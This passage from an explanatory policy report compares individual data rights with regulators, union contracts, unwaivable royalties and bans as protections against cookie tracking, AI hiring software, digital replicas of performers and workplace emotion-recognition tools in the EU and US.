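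Consent management platforms contributed little to the improvement, even though the share of websites using one rose from 11.6% to 40.3%. Sites that designed their own banners improved at about the same time as sites that used a platform. The platforms also differed widely. In 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent, a free tool. Dimova and colleagues found no sign that the platforms pushed their customers to comply after the French case.

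### Complaints, delays and fines

Most people who complain to a data protection authority do not see the company fined. According to noyb, an average of 1.3% of cases led to a fine from 2018 to 2023, and Decision Marketing's *Revealed* reports that no authority's rate reached 10%.

The fine rate understates what regulators achieve, because they can also order a company to stop a practice. The UK's order against Serco protected more than 2,000 employees without a fine. Denmark has the most reject buttons in the table, although Danish law has the courts impose GDPR fines. Some complaints are unfounded and should not lead to a penalty.

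Regulators' delays are harder to excuse. In 2023, noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* reported that authorities had yet to decide more than 85% of its roughly 800 cases, and that 470 complaints had been waiting for more than 18 months. Ordinary complaints may move faster, since noyb tends to bring difficult cases against large companies. But individuals have the least bargaining power with large companies.

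The choice of regulator can matter a great deal. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, the privacy group noyb filed complaints accusing Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to accept new privacy policies. noyb reports that the French regulator, CNIL, took the Google case and fined the company €50 million within about a year. The complaints against the other three, all owned by Meta, went on for years.

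The Irish authority leads many of the largest cases because companies such as Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2023 that 83% of the cross-border complaints the authority received ended in an "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe. Such a settlement can help the person who complained, for example by getting her data deleted, but the company may not change how it treats anyone else. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines advise against these settlements for repeated offences or cases that affect many people. The Council also said that the Board had overruled 75% of the Irish authority's decisions in European cases and demanded tougher action.

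The Council does not think a lack of money explains the weak enforcement, because the authorities' combined budget had doubled since 2016. noyb put the 2022 total at more than €330 million, or about 70 cents per EU resident. The regulators instead emphasise their workload. In its own assessment, the EDPB (2023) said that complaints and investigations were growing in number and in legal and technical complexity. It had issued 11 binding decisions to settle or speed up cross-border cases, and it believed the GDPR's existing tools could work.

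A larger budget does not necessarily lead to larger fines. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years to €37 million in 2023, when it imposed only €1.98 million in fines. Ireland's fines averaged about €476 million a year. A single case can greatly change these totals. The Dutch authority's fine against Uber in August 2026 was more than 400 times its total for 2023. Uber has appealed, and the size of a fine does not show how much a company will eventually pay, or when.

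### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Every year an independent auditor must compare the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law does not forbid using a tool with a low ratio.

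The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and how to request a different selection process. The law firm DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out", but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide an alternative. The employer can therefore refuse the request, and an applicant who needs the job then has to accept the software.

Few employers published audits or notices. In a 2024 study, researchers led by a team at Cornell University had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and, with considerable difficulty, found 116.

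The hundreds of employers with missing audits may not all have broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, an employer meets that test if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether they meet the test, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and some say that they do not. An employer could escape the law by giving the score slightly less weight than an interview, and outsiders could not tell it apart from an employer that was covered and had ignored its duties.

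The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. This was a poor fit for the law because an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected her.

Those who did complain often failed to reach the department. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of which went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

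At the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting a year could cost an employer $547,500, far more than most would save by breaking the law. But employers had little reason to fear a fine while the department was missing most of the problems it could have found.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Since then it has received more money and staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Such advice may persuade some employers to comply before the department contacts them, but it is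 too early to tell how many.

### Colorado's AI Act

Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, if a high-risk AI system contributed substantially to an important decision against someone, the company would have had to tell them the main reasons and how much the system had contributed. The person could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Consumer Reports welcomed these rights in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* but warned that the state would need to enforce them aggressively.

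Nobody ever used them, because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. The AI company xAI challenged the Act in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, weeks before the Act was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a company must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The law no longer requires the company to give the main reasons for the decision. A person can ask the company to correct factual errors in her data, but the company need not correct a prediction or score.

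She can also ask for a human review. The law defines this more strictly than the GDPR does, requiring that the reviewer be trained, consider the relevant evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not "default to the system output". But the company only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer whose software rejects 10,000 applicants a year might argue that reviewing them all would cost too much, and that argument becomes easier to make as the number of rejections grows.

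Colorado's replacement law also kept only weaker versions of the rights and removed most of the duties that would have protected people even if they took no action themselves. According to the privacy group EPIC, the removed duties included a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Solove would rely mainly on duties like these.

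Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company that breaks it will usually get 60 days to correct the violation before facing a lawsuit, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, unlike the Illinois law under which workers won money over fingerprint scans. Legislators set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the attorney general's department would need the equivalent of one extra person working two days a week, although existing staff can help.

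The attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, so a worker who receives one vague explanation is unlikely to be a priority. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year's delay after the final rules appear. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules.

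She can still sue under discrimination law, and a description of the software's role might help her lawyer decide what evidence to seek. From 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct violations.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and offer more to the people they cover. Companies must generally let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But the rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, and they exempt some hiring tools that assess a candidate's ability to do the job.

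Colorado's experience also shows that companies can use their greater resources to fight a public protection before it helps anyone. They can challenge a law in court and lobby over its wording, while most of the people it would protect do neither. But corporate pressure may not fully explain the repeal, since CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad bipartisan support.

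### When a regulator can stand in for bargaining power

Regulators have done best where outsiders can see the breach. A researcher, campaign group or authority can use software to check thousands of cookie banners without the websites' cooperation. But an inspector enforcing New York's law has to find out how much weight a recruiter gave a score, which the employer knows and the applicant does not. Individual rights can help fill this gap, as French drivers' access requests did in the Dutch case against Uber.

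A simple rule also helps, because it leaves the company less to argue about. It is easy to check whether a website has a reject button, though European regulators have disagreed about whether "reject" must appear on the same page as "accept". Terms such as "substantially assist" and "commercially reasonable" leave far more room for dispute, and an employer can keep using its software in the meantime.

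Regulators have limited staff, so they achieve the most when one order changes the treatment of many people. Google's redesign reached users across the EU at once. Regulators could go further by acting against the consent platforms, since Dimova and colleagues estimate that the three largest supply about 60% of the websites that use one. By contrast, a right to human review creates a separate dispute for each rejected applicant, and one official working two days a week cannot examine many of them.

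Website visitors meet these conditions better than workers do, although workers usually have more to lose. A single order from an authority could stop the warehouse employer from using unlawful cameras, and staff could see whether the employer obeyed. But if the scoring software unfairly gave one worker fewer shifts, the authority would need her records, her colleagues' records and someone able to compare them. She might not know she had a reason to complain.

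## Whether collective agreements, unwaivable rights and bans do better

The best-documented test of collective bargaining over AI comes from Hollywood. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118 days, partly to get limits on AI into their contracts with the big studios.

### What writers and actors won in 2023

The writers' contract lets studios use AI but removes one way of saving money with it. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, nothing that AI produces counts as a writer's work. If a studio generates a screenplay and gives it to a writer to revise, the contract treats her as the first writer, so the studio cannot pay her only for a rewrite. The studio must also tell her if any material it gives her is AI-generated, and it cannot make her use AI software. She gets these protections without having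 to sign or refuse anything. But the contract does not oblige studios to commission as many scripts as before, so a writer it covers can still be left without work.

The actors' main concern was digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a studio must describe how it intends to use the replica and get the actor's separate signature. It must normally give her 48 hours' notice before a scan, and it cannot get blanket consent for future projects. The studio owns the replica, but according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a company that bought it from a bankrupt studio would still need the actor's consent to use it. Spirit Airlines' staff had no such protection when the trustees sold their emails.

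The agreement also limits what an actor can sign away. Background actors, who fill out crowds and street scenes, sign a voucher on set, and some vouchers grant the producer rights to their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) tells them that such wording is void where it conflicts with the union contract. Doctorow expects companies to collect new rights through their standard forms, but these vouchers cannot override the contract.

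SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) acknowledges that a producer can still refuse to hire someone who declines a scan. It adds that producers also made scanning a condition of employment before the contract, but less openly. A background actor who needs the day's pay is therefore in much the same position as the warehouse worker, except that she now learns about the condition in advance. A star can refuse more safely because the producer wants her in particular.

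The contract also pays supporting and background actors differently. Suppose a film uses replicas for scenes that would have taken three more days to shoot. A supporting actor on an invented rate of $1,200 a day would normally get another $3,600, because the contract pays for the days she would have worked. A background actor on an invented rate of $200 a day gets nothing extra if her replica stays in the background of the same film, because her pay for the scan covers that use. Some highly paid actors also get no automatic payment, but they can negotiate payment before they sign.

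Background actors have a separate protection, because studios must hire a certain number of them before filling out a crowd with replicas.

It is hard to tell how much of this the strike achieved for them. In July 2023 the studios' bargaining body, AMPTP, said that its proposal already limited a background actor's replica to the film she was working on, and required her consent and a minimum payment for any other use. SAG-AFTRA had described the offer very differently. If the studios' account was accurate, the final terms on reuse were close to what they had offered as the strike began. But they made that offer to a union that was ready to strike, so the offer does not show what background actors would have got without one.

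### The video game deal and the 2026 contracts

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024 and approved a new contract a year later, with 95% in favour. TRT World lists the nine companies it covers. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that a performer earns a fee for each line of AI-generated speech from her replica, with a line being about ten words. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay. She can therefore check the payment, unlike most authors whose publishers license their books to AI companies.

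The contract protects a performer less when a company builds a replica of her without using her union work. The company usually still needs her consent, but Mondaq notes that it can mostly negotiate the price freely. The 2026 film and television contract addressed a similar gap by requiring studios to pay at least the standard daily rate for such a replica, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Like the minimum advance in the publishing example, this requirement stops the stronger party from bargaining the price down to almost nothing.

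Another change protects the union's bargaining power. Under the 2023 contract, a studio could use a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented. The new contract forbids this wherever the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without that rule, studios could have stockpiled replicas and waited out the next strike. From July 2027, studios will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

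The union got less on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy a real person. It was expected to ask for a fee equal to an actor's pay whenever a studio used one, a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it. They agreed to use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", which the contract does not define. A studio must first notify the union and bargain. If the studio breaks the rules, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor would have earned. The union expects the delay and the risk to deter studios.

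Some members wanted an outright ban. Chuck Slavin, a background actor, told the Miami Herald that the deal "normalizes" replicas and synthetic performers. Actors approved the contract in June (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and it lasts until mid-2030. If AI performers become much cheaper before then, the union will have to rely on how an arbitrator interprets three vague words in the contract.

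Both unions won least on AI training. If a studio licenses an actor's performances to an outside AI company for money, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The writers' 2026 contract has a similar clause, according to the WGA. Neither clause sets a payment or gives the union a veto, and the actors' version does not apply if the studio trains its own model. Studios usually own the copyright in the films and scripts, so they can license them without permission from actors or writers. The unions did better where the studios needed something from their members. For example, the actors' contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before making a replica of them perform in a new film.

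### Works councils in Germany and France

Meta's staff petitioned against the recording of their keystrokes but had no legal power to delay it. Many European employees have a works council that can go to court if an employer introduces technology without involving the council. How much that helps depends on the country and the technology.

A German works council's right to block monitoring technology does not extend to every AI tool. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT. According to the law firm Littler, the employer had published guidelines allowing staff to use the chatbot, but only through private accounts they paid for themselves. The court reasoned that the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so it was not monitoring them. The decision therefore does little to weaken the council's veto over the kind of software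 the warehouse employer uses.

In France, an employer must consult the council but can go ahead even if it objects. A court in Nanterre enforced this duty in February 2025, when it suspended a company's AI tools until the council had given its opinion. The company argued that it was only running a pilot. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* explains that staff had already used some of the tools for months, so the court treated this as the start of the real project. But a year later, a Paris court decided that Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 was not an important enough project to require consultation, as the title of CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* indicates.

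A works council that wins such a case delays a French employer by a month or two if it calls in an expert, according to Mondaq. That may be enough to get some changes. CS Group France paused two software tools while it waited for a ruling on its council's claim, according to an order of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026). No employee had to object individually and risk annoying a manager. But a determined employer can listen to the council's opinion and then install the software unchanged.

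### California's law on replica clauses

California passed a law in 2024, known as AB 2602, that also protects performers without a union contract. Since January 2025, a clause that allows new performances by a digital replica is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It lets the replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
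3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract covers replicas.

Because a clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three conditions, performers can still waive the right in some cases. A performer with no lawyer and no union can sign away her replica rights if the clause describes the uses specifically enough, and one with a lawyer may be bound even by a vague clause. The law mainly stops companies from getting broad rights from people who had no help understanding what they were signing.

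A lawyer gives a performer less bargaining power than a union does. A lawyer can tell an unknown actor that a clause is bad, but if the actor refuses it, the producer can hire another actor. A union can set the same terms for both actors. The law also leaves the performer to challenge the clause herself, even though she may hope the company will hire her again.

### Payments that nobody can sign away

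Some laws guarantee creators a payment instead of a veto. Visual artists in the EU and UK have a resale right, which they cannot waive. It entitles them to a royalty when a dealer or auction house resells their work. In the UK the royalty started at 4% of the resale price. An artist whose painting resold for €20,000 would get €800, even if she had first sold it for €500.

Dealers feared that buyers would pay less for art or trade elsewhere. If prices had fallen, artists could have lost on the first sale what they gained on later ones, much as the author in the earlier example lost her advance. The economists Kathryn Graddy, Noah Horowitz and Stefan Szymanski studied the British market for the government in 2008, two years after the right took effect there. They found no evidence that it had lowered prices or driven sales abroad. This suggests that the royalty raised the incomes of the artists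 who received it. Those artists tended to be established, since an unknown painter's work rarely reaches an auction.

American musicians have a similar guarantee for internet and satellite radio. When a station uses the licence the law provides, half the royalties go to whoever owns the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. SoundExchange, a non-profit, pays the featured artist directly, so her label cannot keep her share to recover an advance.

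Artists get less under ordinary contracts. The UK's competition regulator found that royalty rates in major labels' deals averaged 23.3% in 2021. On royalties of $100,000, the American rule would give the featured artist $45,000, while a contract at that rate would give her $23,300, which the label might keep if she still owed it money. The comparison is rough because it mixes two countries and two kinds of service. Labels may also have reduced advances to make up for the direct payments.

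The American guarantee doesn't cover on-demand services such as Spotify, which negotiate with the labels instead of using the statutory licence, so the artist's contract determines her share. As listeners moved from radio to on-demand streaming, the guarantee covered less of what they heard. A payment right for AI training would need to apply however the developer obtained its licence, or labels and publishers could avoid it by negotiating directly with developers.

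### Collective licences and the societies that run them

A collecting society can license thousands of authors' works at once and share out the fees. In April 2025 the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it would develop a licence for training generative AI, together with the bodies that represent authors and publishers. It aimed the licence at people who could not make their own deals, and joining would be voluntary. The announcement gave no price for AI companies and no rate for authors.

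Existing licences give some idea of what authors might earn. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which pays British writers for uses such as photocopying in schools, has been distributing roughly £40 million a year among about 100,000 of them, an average of around £400 each. Few of them could have collected this money alone, but it would not replace a lost commission.

A society can also bring a case that no single member could afford. The German music society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, so the songwriters did not have to sue or prove anything themselves. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

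But collecting societies are intermediaries too. The German society VG Wort collected money legally owed to authors for the copying of their work, and for years it passed a fixed share to their publishers, up to half for academic works. Martin Vogel, an author and copyright expert, sued. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort could not pay publishers out of the authors' money, and it had to recover payments from previous years. Publishers then lobbied for a new law, and since 2021 they have been able to take a share again, though authors normally keep at least two-thirds.

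Authors probably ended up with more than they had before Vogel sued. But their right had been unwaivable in principle all along, and the society that managed it had still given publishers part of its value. Members can vote on how a society divides its income, but publishers are often members too.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The AI Act bans some practices outright. Since February 2025 employers in the EU have not been allowed to use AI to infer their workers' emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, even if the workers consent. The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

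Before the AI Act, regulators could sometimes stop this kind of analysis, but only case by case. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined a bank about €650,000 for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank had relied on legitimate interest, so the authority had to examine whether the bank had weighed that interest properly. Under the Act, an employer cannot use that justification to monitor its staff this way.

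The ban is narrow, however. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover software that infers emotions only from written text, because text is not biometric data. An employer could therefore stop analysing workers' voices and score the mood of their emails instead, unless another law prevented it. The guidelines also do not count tiredness as an emotion, so a camera that detects a sleepy driver is legal. A call centre may use AI to detect anger in a customer's voice, but not in an employee's. There is still no good evidence on how many employers have stopped using the banned tools.

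### The Platform Work Directive's deadline

The EU's Platform Work Directive closes part of this gap for people who work through apps. It bars platforms from processing any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, including data from text. Platforms also may not collect data while she is not working or offering to work, read her private conversations, or use data to predict whether she will join a union. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees. A human must also make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone.

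Most of these workers do not have the protection yet. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft the day before the deadline.

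The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country passes its own law. A courier in Berlin therefore cannot rely on the new bans in a claim against her platform, though the GDPR still applies. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, but the process is slow and couriers would receive none of the money. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for missing a 2021 deadline on protecting whistleblowers.

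Platforms may also avoid employing workers directly. In German food delivery, many couriers work for subcontractors instead of the platform whose app they use. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on this arrangement, and Germany's upper house has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly.

The directive combines its bans with collective rights. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about automated systems and provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another. But the law firm Littler, which advises employers, points out that worker representation varies greatly between countries. Where couriers have no representatives, the duty to consult may achieve little.

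### How the alternatives compare with individual rights

| Protection | Who benefits | What she has to do | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual right | Anyone the law covers, if she uses it | Refuse, object or complain | Make agreement a condition of the job |
| Collective agreement | Workers at companies that signed | Usually little | Hire only people who consent, or work with non-union staff |
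| Unwaivable payment | Creators whose work earns the covered royalties | Usually register with a society | Cut other pay, or license outside the scheme |
| Ban | Everyone in the banned setting | Nothing | Switch to a similar practice that the law still allows |

Bans require no action from workers, but they cover only the few practices legislators have agreed to prohibit. The EU banned emotion inference, which few employers depended on, but classified software that scores workers' performance as high-risk. The warehouse employer can keep using that software if it follows the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators may find it easiest to ban practices that employers won't fight hard to keep, which would make bans look more effective than they would be against a profitable practice.

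Comparing Hollywood's unions with individual rights is also unfair because unions are strongest where workers already have leverage. Film actors can shut down a production worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and audiences care who is on the screen. The results credited to a collective agreement therefore partly reflect the workers' position before they signed it. SAG-AFTRA also campaigned for California's replica law, so that protection partly reflects the union's strength too. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

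Background actors provide a fairer test, because studios can replace them almost as easily as the warehouse employer can replace its staff. They gained notice, a limit on reuse and a quota of human jobs, none of which they would likely have won individually. But they still cannot safely refuse a scan, and they get the least from the contract when a studio uses one.

The missed deadline may soon allow a better comparison. Bolt's drivers work under the new rules in Estonia but not yet in neighbouring Latvia. If researchers could get suspension and pay records from both countries, they could see whether drivers fare better in Tallinn than in Riga.
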